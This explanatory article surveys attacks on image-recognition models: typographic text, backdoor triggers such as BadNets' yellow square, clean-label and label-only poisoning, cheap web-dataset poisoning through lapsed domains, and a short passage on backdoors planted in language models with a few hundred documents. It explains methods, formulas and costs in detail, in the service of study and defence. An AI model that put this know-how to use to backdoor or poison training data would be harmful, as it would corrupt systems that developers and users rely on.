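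Attacks that use text blended into a scene can also work on physical objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, notes that an earlier attack of this kind misled leading models in physical settings. The several generations of chatbots released since GPT-4.1 mini may well resist these attacks better, but a high score on tests with handwritten notes would not be enough to show it.

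The meaning of the added text matters much more than its appearance. In a sample of 600 pictures, Lu, Yin and Huang found that adding text lowered the average accuracy of two open models from 89% to 57%. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise restyling the words raised accuracy only to 65%, while removing them or making them meaningless raised it to 87%.

Defences are difficult because the models often need to read. A chatbot that ignored all writing could not identify a medicine from its label or follow a road sign. Lu, Yin and Huang's defence makes two copies of the picture, replaces suspicious words with different irrelevant ones in each, and accepts a new answer only if both copies produce it. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the hardest attack from 54.8% to 76.7%. But Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score on ordinary questions that required reading when the defence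 was used. *Dyslexify* (2025) instead suppresses the parts of CLIP that respond most to writing. It needs no retraining but requires access to the model's internals, so a user of a commercial chatbot could not apply it.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The successes described here were all demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. The same is true of an early attack on face recognition, in which researchers printed patterns on glasses frames so that the system would mistake the wearer for someone else. Eykholt and colleagues point out that this attack was tested in stable conditions, with little change in pose, distance or lighting, so its success is weak evidence that it would work on cameras in a street or an airport.

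To confirm a real attack, investigators would need evidence that someone had altered the object to mislead a machine, and a record from the system showing that the alteration caused the error. A defaced sign and a car that missed it would not be enough, because graffiti on road signs is common and cars also miss clean signs. After the Williston crash, the NTSB could read the car's data only with Tesla's help, and no picture of the truck existed. With records like those, investigators could easily mistake a deliberate attack for an ordinary failure, and rumours of attacks could start without any basis.

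## How does poisoned training data plant a chosen mistake?

Someone who alters a road sign or a picture file has to exploit a weakness the model already has, but an attacker who can tamper with the training data can add a new weakness. The attacker can even choose a mistake that a model trained on clean data would rarely make, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it has a yellow square on it.

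### What the attacker wants

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, cite one that cut test accuracy by 11% by changing 3% of the training set, even against strong defences.

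A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one image the attacker chose in advance, and leaves its other answers almost unchanged. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage-screening system to pass one particular bag. The attacker doesn't have to alter the bag or its scan, but has to know, when preparing the poisoned data, what the scan will look like. A backdoor works on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen, but someone has to put the trigger in front of the camera or into the file.

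### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how well a backdoor can hide. They imagined a company that pays a contractor to train its model and accepts the result if it does well on the company's own test images. Acting as a dishonest contractor, they started with 8,612 pictures of American road signs and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, onto copies of some stop signs. They labelled these copies "speed limit" and trained a detector on them together with the normal pictures. In other versions, they used a small picture of a bomb or a flower as the trigger instead of the square.

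Researchers usually report two numbers for a backdoor, both defined in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
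| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The yellow-square model's overall accuracy was only 0.7 points below the honestly trained model's, so the company would probably have accepted it. But all three backdoored models did 4 to 12 points worse on ordinary speed-limit signs, and a company that checked each class separately might have become suspicious of the bomb version.

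A square stuck on a sign could cause mistakes by itself, so Gu and colleagues also tested its effect on a model trained without poisoned data. In that test, the backdoor was meant to make the model mislabel any type of sign, with no specific wrong label as the target. With the square present, the clean model still got 82.0% of signs right, while the backdoored model got 1.3%, so the poisoned training caused nearly all of the effect.

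They also put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a trigger pasted in by computer can carry over to a real object, but not how reliably.

The attackers in *BadNets* controlled the whole training process, and in some experiments with handwritten digits they had to change the training settings to make the attack work. In most later attacks, the developer trains the model and the attacker can tamper only with the data.

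A backdoor can also survive when someone adapts the model to another task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored model to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean pictures. The new model got 74.9% of ordinary signs right but only 61.6% of those with the yellow square. A model adapted from a backdoor-free one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still did harm, although much less than before the retraining. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes later attacks on widely shared image networks such as CLIP, in which one corrupted network passes its backdoor on to every system other developers build on it.

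### Why the trigger outweighs the sign

A toy model shows how a few bad examples can have so much influence. Suppose a model tells stop signs from speed-limit signs with two features. The shape feature is −1 for a stop sign and +1 for a speed-limit sign. The trigger feature is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 if it is not. With a weight *v* for shape and a weight *w* for the trigger,

score = *v* × shape + *w* × trigger

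probability of "speed limit" = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−score))

Suppose *v* has reached 4 and *w* is still 0. An ordinary stop sign then has a score of −4, and the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 1.8%. The training set contains 990 clean photographs, 495 of each sign, and 10 poisoned ones, which show stop signs with the square but are labeled "speed limit".

Call the model's probability of "speed limit" *p*, and let *y* be 1 if that is the photograph's label and 0 if it isn't. The gradient for the trigger's weight from one photograph is

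(*p* − *y*) × trigger

For a clean photograph the trigger feature is 0, so the gradient is 0 and the photograph has no effect on *w*. For a poisoned photograph *y* is 1 and *p* is always below 1, so the gradient is negative and training raises *w* by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The table shows *w* growing with *v* fixed at 4.

| Trigger's weight *w* | Upward push from each poisoned photograph | "Speed limit", stop sign with the square | "Speed limit", ordinary stop sign |
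| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Once *w* passes 4, the square outweighs the shape of the sign. Without the square, the model multiplies *w* by zero, so the last column never changes and a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the planted mistake.

The poisoned photographs also push down the shape's weight, *v*, because they pair the shape of a stop sign with the wrong label. Here the clean photographs counteract them. At the start, the ten poisoned photographs push *v* down by 0.982 each, or 9.8 in total, while the 990 clean ones push it up by 0.018 each, or 17.8 in total. As *w* grows and the model learns to give the poisoned photographs the attacker's label, their push on *v* fades too.

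With one poisoned photograph instead of ten, *w* would rise about a tenth as fast, but still nothing would push it down. The attack is weaker if the trigger also appears in correctly labelled clean data. If five ordinary stop signs in that data happened to have a yellow square on them, each would push *w* down in proportion to *p*. The pushes would balance when 10 × (1 − *p*) = 5 × *p*, which gives a probability of 67%, so the attack would still work. With 20 such signs, the probability would settle at 33% and the attack would fail. An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that seldom appears in the clean data.

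A backdoor is in effect a planted shortcut. A real network has no ready-made weight for the trigger, such as a yellow square, so it must first learn to detect it. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in a backdoored road-sign model, where three groups of values in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by leaving the correct label on every corrupted image. The attacker therefore doesn't need to control the labelling. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the attacker could put the images online and wait for a program to collect them as training data.

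The obvious way to plant a backdoor with correct labels, putting the yellow square on speed-limit signs, barely works in the toy model. The shape already gives these photographs a 98.2% probability of the right label, so each one raises *w* by only 0.018 at the start, about 55 times less than a mislabelled stop sign. The ineffectiveness also shows up in practice. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) tried this approach with several triggers in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, and it never succeeded more than 0.1% of the time.

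A clean-label attacker therefore has to make the trigger more useful to the network. One early method, which Dao and colleagues describe, alters the images so that the network has trouble recognising the real object, then adds the trigger, which makes the network more likely to rely on it. Another method is to choose a pattern that networks learn very easily. *Checkerboard* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives one mathematically, without any training data or model. The pattern is a faint chessboard of alternating pixels that changes each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

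When just 20 of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, contained a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, the attack success rate was 95.72%. The attack also works on photographs of normal size. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, poisoning 0.4% of the images gave a success rate above 83% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But such a fine pattern would be hard to print and photograph, so the method mainly suits attackers who can submit picture files.

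### Making a dog resemble one particular fish

For an attacker who wants a single image misclassified, Shafahi and colleagues found a method called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call one particular photograph of a fish, the target *t*, a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base *b*, and looks for an altered image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

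‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f* gives the list of features that the network computes just before its final scores, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The first term is small when the image has nearly the same features as the fish. The second is small when its pixels are nearly those of the dog, and *β* sets how much this matters. Suppose *β* is 0.25 and the unaltered dog differs from the fish by 100 in features. Its total is 100, because its pixels haven't changed. An altered copy that differs from the fish by 2 in features and from the original dog by 30 in pixels has a total of 2 + 0.25 × 30 = 9.5, which is much better for the attacker. A person still sees a dog in the altered copy and labels it "dog".

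The developer then trains the model with this image in the training set. To label it correctly, the model has to move the boundary between the classes so that a point deep among the fish falls on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too. The target is not in the training set, so its correct label does not counteract this shift. The other fish in the training set do limit the shift, but with thousands of features the boundary can usually tilt enough to take in one unusual point and still leave most of the fish on the fish side.

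Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a classifier that used an already trained network, Inception-v3, to compute features and trained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time. A single poisoned image caused the chosen mistake every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The poisoned image rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

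The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, however odd. The attack became much harder when training could change the whole network. In an experiment with aeroplanes and frogs, the early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again. The target aeroplane kept the features of an aeroplane, and the boundary hardly moved. To get round this, the researchers used about 50 poisoned images and laid a faint copy of the target over each. The attack then succeeded up to 60% of the time.

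### Matching the push of a mislabelled image

*MetaPoison* (2020) described the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. The attack works by estimating how the poisoned images would change the next few steps of training, which takes a great deal of computing. Geiping and colleagues found a method, gradient matching, that needs less.

If an attacker could put the target in the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would do the rest, because the target's gradient would push the weights towards the mistake. A person checking the labels might notice such an image. So the attacker alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction. Suppose the mislabelled target would raise one weight by 0.3 and lower another by 0.4. Ten altered images that each raise the first by 0.03 and lower the second by 0.04 would have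 the same effect, although none of them shows the target. Write *g*ₜ for the gradient of the mislabelled target and *g*ₚ for the sum of the gradients of the altered images. The attacker then minimises

1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ) ÷ (‖*g*ₜ‖ × ‖*g*ₚ‖)

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The attacker computes all this on one finished network, but the developer's network starts with random weights and changes throughout training. Geiping and colleagues checked whether the match lasts throughout that process. In normal training, the steps on average pushed against the attacker's label for most of the run, but when the poisoned images were included, the steps kept pushing slightly towards it until the end.

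The researchers compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by changing pixel values by up to 16 on a 255-step scale in 1% of the training images. Gradient matching made newly trained networks misclassify the target 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and 1.25% for feature collision. These rates come from only ten targets. In a separate benchmark with 100 trials and half the permitted change, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time. On that benchmark, images made with one network design succeeded 36% of the time on a similar design and 8% on a less similar one.

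Gradient matching also works on the full ImageNet, where changing 0.05% of the training images, or roughly 650, by up to 8 steps made a new ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues then uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing how. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but it was the top prediction in only one. The test used a single target and allowed changes of up to 32 steps, which are easier to see. The poison had some effect on the commercial system, but the effect was much weaker than in the laboratory.

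### Changing only the labels

Developers often pay large numbers of anonymous workers to label pictures. These workers can't change the pictures, but *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing the labels alone can plant a backdoor. This had seemed impossible because the trigger would never appear in the training set.

FLIP, a method from Jha and colleagues, resembles gradient matching but changes labels instead of pixels. The attacker first trains a network on ordinary poisoned data, with the trigger in the pictures, and records how the weights change. The attacker then searches for wrong labels on unaltered pictures that would change the weights in nearly the same way. When Jha and colleagues switched 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, a faint wave pattern made the network give the attacker's label 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures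 fell by 1.8 percentage points.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 switched labels. With the wave pattern they got 99.7%, almost exactly the published figure. With a small patch of black and white pixels as the trigger, they got 32.4%, compared with a published 99.9%. The second result comes from one run, and the triggers may have differed. Jha and colleagues put a patch in each of the four corners, while the patch Dey and Islam describe changed only nine pixels. At the least, the attack seems to depend heavily on the details of the trigger.

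In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that FLIP and similar attacks worked only on simple collections such as CIFAR-10, where they lowered accuracy by more than five points. FLIP did much worse when the developer's network had a different design from the attacker's. Jha and colleagues had reported better results, including when the designs differed, but they attacked one class at a time, while Xu and colleagues wanted the trigger to work on pictures of every class.

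Label-only attacks lower accuracy because the attacker can only relabel existing pictures, and whatever those pictures have in common also appears in ordinary test pictures. If the attacker relabels 5% of the training set, the model may get a similar share of ordinary pictures wrong. Xu and colleagues addressed this by having the attacker choose a trigger that needs very few wrong labels. Their program searches for a variation that already occurs within every class and is easy to recognise, such as a certain background colour. The attacker relabels the pictures that show it most strongly, and later uses an image generator to add it to any picture.

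The new attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on six collections, including the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by at most one point. This extends label-only backdoors well beyond small benchmarks, but only for picture files, because the generator has to repaint the picture before the model receives it. The generator also needs a label for what the picture shows. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, the researchers note that they always supplied the correct label and did not test the generator with a guessed one.

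### Ordinary objects as triggers

An attacker who faces a live camera needs a trigger that can be worn or carried. Dao and colleagues describe an employee who puts on a certain pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system mistakes him for the chief executive. Earlier attacks of this kind needed mislabelled training photographs in which the sunglasses were plainly visible. Dao and colleagues wanted an attack that used correctly labelled training photographs with no visible sunglasses. Yasur, Lederer and colleagues (2026) call this type of attack "trigger-free" in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, a survey of 18 methods.

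Their attacker takes real photographs of the employee wearing the sunglasses, then alters about 30 ordinary photographs of the chief executive, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. During training, the altered photographs push the network's weights in the same direction as photographs of the employee mislabelled as the chief executive would. The researchers could make out the shape of sunglasses when they amplified the alterations, so the altered photographs do contain some trace of the trigger, though a person wouldn't normally see it.

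They tested this on two collections they had partly photographed themselves, one of 100 people's faces and one of 46 kinds of animal. In each case the developer started from an existing network and retrained all of it. The table compares gradient matching, the best of the three versions they tried, with mislabelled photographs of the real object and mislabelled photographs with a picture of the object pasted in.

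| Trigger | Altered images, correct labels | Real object, wrong labels | Pasted object, wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunglasses (faces) | 99.1% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| Fake beard (faces) | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball (cats) | 75.3% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone (cats) | 61.5% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

With about 30 poisoned images, the hidden version worked roughly as well as the crude one. Faces were easier to attack, probably because sunglasses are always on the face, while a tennis ball can appear anywhere in a picture and at any size. The last column shows that a network trained on a pasted picture of the trigger often fails to respond to the real object, so a high success rate with a digital trigger is poor evidence of a threat to a system that uses a camera.

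The results probably overstate the hidden attack's success a little. The researchers measured success on all of the trigger photographs, including the half they had used to design the attack. They also tried only one pair of classes for each trigger. The attacker had to know the design of the developer's network. Images made for ResNet-18 worked 81.5% of the time on that design but no more than 0.4% of the time on three others. Designing the images for all four at once raised success to between 87% and 94% on the three convolutional networks, but only to 37% on a small vision transformer.

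Other researchers have planted physical backdoors in detectors, mostly with mislabelled data. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews attacks in which the detector overlooks a person wearing a particular T-shirt. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), the T-shirt attacks needed many real photographs, including extra ones from conditions where the trigger had worked badly. Abbasi and colleagues report that physical triggers can be very effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and camera quality. *DETOUR* (2026) tries to reduce this sensitivity, with a common mug as the trigger. The researchers photographed the mug from several sides and put it into the training images at many sizes and positions. They report that the trained detector responds to it anywhere in the picture.

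*FIGhost* (2025), a study of road-sign recognition, points out that a trigger left in the street, such as a sticker or traffic cone, affects every vulnerable car that passes. The attacker also has to come back to remove it and may get caught. Some researchers have therefore tried triggers that an attacker can switch on from a distance, such as a laser dot. *FIGhost* also found little work on physical backdoors in vision-language models. One exception is BadVLMDriver, which *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes as using objects such as roadside signs to mislead a model that helps drive a car.

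## How much training data must an attacker control?

Attacks on models that learn from web pictures have worked when the attacker controlled as few as three of 3 million training images. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of about 40,000 images in a popular dataset for $60. But success depends heavily on how researchers run the test, and several attacks that looked strong in their original papers almost always failed under common conditions.

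### Three images in three million

Attacks need the lowest poisoning rates against models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures that nobody has checked. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million web pictures. In one attack, they tried to make the model give a wrong label, such as "basketball", to one particular photograph by adding copies of it to the training set with captions about basketball. Three copies made the model choose the attacker's label from 1,000 options 40% of the time.

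They also planted a backdoor by putting a small patch on 300 pictures, or 0.01% of the set. The patch covered less than 1% of each picture, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Neither attack measurably lowered the models' ordinary accuracy.

The attacker needs several different captions because training can match a picture to a caption by changing either CLIP's image network or its text network, and only a change to the image network helps the attacker. If one photograph comes with many captions, changing how the model represents the photograph is easier than changing how it represents every caption.

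*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) contrasts the 0.01% rate with the 1% to 10% that attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Gradient matching needed 0.05% of ImageNet, and the checkerboard trigger needed 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Those attackers also had to keep every label correct, while Carlini and Terzis could write any caption.

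*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested attackers who could replace pictures in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, but could not change the captions. The attackers therefore replaced pictures whose captions already mentioned the label they wanted. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the set, a model trained on the altered set gave the target image that label 60% of the time.

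### Poisoning the hardest images

The number of images an attacker needs also depends on which ones they poison. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that gets the images for each class from a different supplier, one of whom is dishonest. The dishonest supplier can add a trigger to images of one class but cannot change their labels, and knows nothing about the other classes or the company's model.

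Their presentation of the study illustrates the idea with stop signs, where the trigger helps the model most if the sign is hard to recognise. In the earlier toy model, a picture whose correct label already had a probability of 98.2% raised the trigger's weight by only 0.018. If that probability were 30%, the picture would raise the weight by 0.7, about 39 times as much.

The researchers used an existing network to pick out hard images, meaning those least like the rest of their class. They poisoned 250 CIFAR-10 images, 0.5% of the training set, with a small patch. On a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 31% of the time with randomly chosen images and 86% to 90% of the time with hard ones, depending on the network used to choose them. With a more effective trigger and only 25 poisoned images, it succeeded 13% of the time with easy images, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones, averaged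 over three runs.

Choosing hard images helped much less on a collection of German traffic signs. When the attacker poisoned 0.19% of the training set with the patch, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with random images and 7% to 10% of the time with hard ones. A striped trigger worked better, but choosing hard images raised its success rate only from 48% to between 52% and 55%. One way of choosing hard images, which used pictures from unrelated classes, sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

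The table compares these results with two attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Model and training set | Poisoned images | Share of the set | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision, one target | Last layer of Inception-v3, 1,801 photographs of dogs and fish | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Backdoor in hard images | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 90% |
| Gradient matching, one target | ResNet-18, ImageNet | About 650 | 0.05% | 80% |
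| Wrong captions, one target | CLIP, Conceptual Captions | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Patch backdoor | CLIP, Conceptual Captions | 300 | 0.01% | About 50% |
| Replaced pictures, one target | CLIP, LAION-400M | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

The single poisoned image makes up the largest share of training data in the table, while the 1,000 images make up one of the smallest. The number of images is usually a better guide to the attacker's effort than the share, because the attacker has to prepare and place each one. The success rates are harder to compare because some attacks target one photograph and others plant a backdoor.

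### The same attacks under common conditions

Each team designed its own test, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first recreated the original tests of four attacks, two aimed at a single image and two that planted backdoors. The attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. The researchers then tested all four under the same conditions. Each attack could alter 500 of CIFAR-10's training images, or 1%, changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, and the networks were trained from scratch. Across 100 trials, their success rates ranged from 0.7% to 2.7%.

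Gradient matching held up better, at 26%. That is an average over three network designs, two of which the attacker had not seen.

Several features of the original tests had helped the attackers. Some tests used older networks that few developers would choose, and some allowed changes that people could easily see. Most left out random flipping and cropping of the training images, a routine step in training. With a more typical training procedure that included this step, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%. In another test, the researchers flipped the target photograph from left to right after the attacker had prepared the poison, and feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. The attacker therefore has to predict the target picture very precisely.

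Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set. Success rates rose for some attacks and fell for others, so two studies are not comparable just because they poison the same percentage of their training data.

Poisoning can still do harm despite these results. The benchmark covered only faint changes to images, so it offers little evidence about attackers who can use false labels or captions. One attack that succeeded 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 reached 44% on TinyImageNet, a larger collection, with 250 poisoned images. A low success rate on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that an attack will fail on another.

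### How an attacker could get access

Zhao and colleagues list three weak points in data collection: public datasets, automatic downloading from the web, and outside suppliers. Hired labellers are another. The label-switching attack on CIFAR-10 changed 1,000 of 50,000 labels, and one worker on a large job might label that many pictures. But the attack needs wrong labels on particular pictures, and a worker may not be able to choose which ones to label. Souly, Rando and colleagues point out that attackers could also infiltrate the contractors who write training data for language models, but add that researchers know less about how practical this would be (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

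Carlini and colleagues worked out in detail a practical way for an attacker to control some of the pictures in a web dataset. LAION-400M lists web addresses and captions but doesn't contain the pictures, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download them from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some website owners stop paying for their domain names. Anyone can then buy a lapsed name and put a different picture at the old address, and the dataset will still pair that address with the original caption.

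The researchers estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost no more than $60 a year. For 400 million images, that is

400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 images

or about 0.15 cents each. This is 40 times as many as the 1,000 replacements in their experiment. However, $60 buys the cheapest images, whatever their captions. For the experiment, they needed images with suitable captions, and allowed a budget of $1,000.

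Even a new dataset can have this weakness. On the day COYO-700M, a similar list, came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domain names to lapse.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They hosted no images on the domains, so nobody received altered data. They ran the poisoning experiment on their own copy of a dataset.

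After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, those of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added SHA-256 hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A downloader can compute the hash of each picture and discard any that doesn't match the list. The researchers also added this check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

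The check rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard about 62% of the pictures still online. A more tolerant hash would keep more of them, but an attacker could design pictures to pass it. Hashes also cannot detect pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers collected them. Three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes.

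### Do larger datasets dilute the poison?

In the toy model of the yellow square, clean photographs without the square did not affect the trigger's weight. This suggests that a backdoor attack does not need a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger datasets may not be harder to poison in this way.

The strongest evidence for this comes from language models. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

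Carlini and Terzis found a similar pattern in images. When they kept the number of poisoned pictures at 300 and increased the training set from 50,000 to 3 million, the backdoor stayed about equally strong, judging by how similarly CLIP represented different pictures with the patch. With 75 poisoned pictures, it was just as strong up to a million training pictures but weaker at two and three million. A backdoor may therefore still work when poisoned pictures are a tiny share of the dataset, but the number it needs can still rise with the dataset's size. The test stopped at 3 million pictures, far fewer than the largest collections contain.

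Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this, mainly in language models. The researchers told a model to answer in German, had it write lists of numbers, and used the lists to train a second copy of the model. Every request for a list included the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. After training on 5,000 of these lists alone, the second model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested without that name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a user mentioned Michael, but not when a user mentioned other names.

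In the poisoned data, the name and the task of writing numbers always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the better clue. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula:

strength of the backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If *a* is 50 and *c* is 1,500, the researchers' illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% without clean data. The strength rises to 63% with 5,000 matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000, but stays at 3%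 with unrelated data. The formula doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes worked without any clean data.

Clarke and colleagues also ran one image experiment, using a small network that recognised handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. The network classified 9.8% of these as "7". After the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

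The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean pictures. So in this experiment, clean data spread an existing backdoor to new classes rather than creating one. The result shows the effect can occur in images, but an experiment with a small network and simple digits is weak evidence about how common it is in modern image recognisers.

### Poisoning in self-defence

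Some artists poison their own pictures to discourage companies from training image generators on them without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this that can, for example, slightly alter a picture of a dog so that a generator's image network represents it as a cat. The picture still looks like a dog and has a caption about dogs, but a model trained on enough such pictures will draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

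About 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in several generators, including Stable Diffusion XL. So few can work because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures of most things. In a collection of 600 million pictures, more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. In the tests on existing generators, the altered pictures were also added to an update of 100,000 new pictures, so 100 of them made up about 0.1% of the update.

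Clean data does dilute Nightshade. The number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same or related things, averaging about 2% of them. At that rate, an attack would need 100 altered pictures for a concept with 5,000 clean ones, and 1,000 for a concept with 50,000. This difference from a backdoor makes sense because Nightshade has no trigger. It has to change what the model does with an ordinary word such as "dog", and every clean picture of a dog works against that change.

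Companies can also try to remove the poison. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) altered pictures with publicly available protection tools, then trained a system to recognise the alterations and subtract them. The system detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers said they wanted to warn artists and encourage better protection. The university also reported that people had downloaded Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, almost nine million times.

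*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested ordinary image-editing models on six kinds of image protection. Given a simple text instruction, the models removed many of the protective changes and did so better than existing specialised methods. Artists therefore cannot rely on such protection to keep their work out of a model, although cleaning every picture would add to a company's costs.

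### The search for real attacks

Nightshade's popularity suggests that people have put many poisoned pictures online, but download counts do not show whether those pictures have damaged any model. Nightshade targets image generators rather than recognisers.

Carlini and colleagues searched for attackers who had already used lapsed domains by looking for websites that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, they found one clear match among the sites with more than ten pictures. Its new owner, a domain reseller, had replaced every picture with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, most websites had at least one changed picture, so the researchers checked a sample of a few thousand and found nothing malicious.

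Their search used data from 2022 and covered only one way of poisoning a dataset. They knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset, and none of the later studies discussed here documents a confirmed attack on an image recogniser in use. The closest example is a test of Google's commercial training service in which Geiping and colleagues poisoned their own data.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary accuracy tests, and outsiders often cannot inspect a company's training data. To confirm an attack, investigators would need to find the altered images and show that the model makes the attacker's intended mistake only when trained on them.

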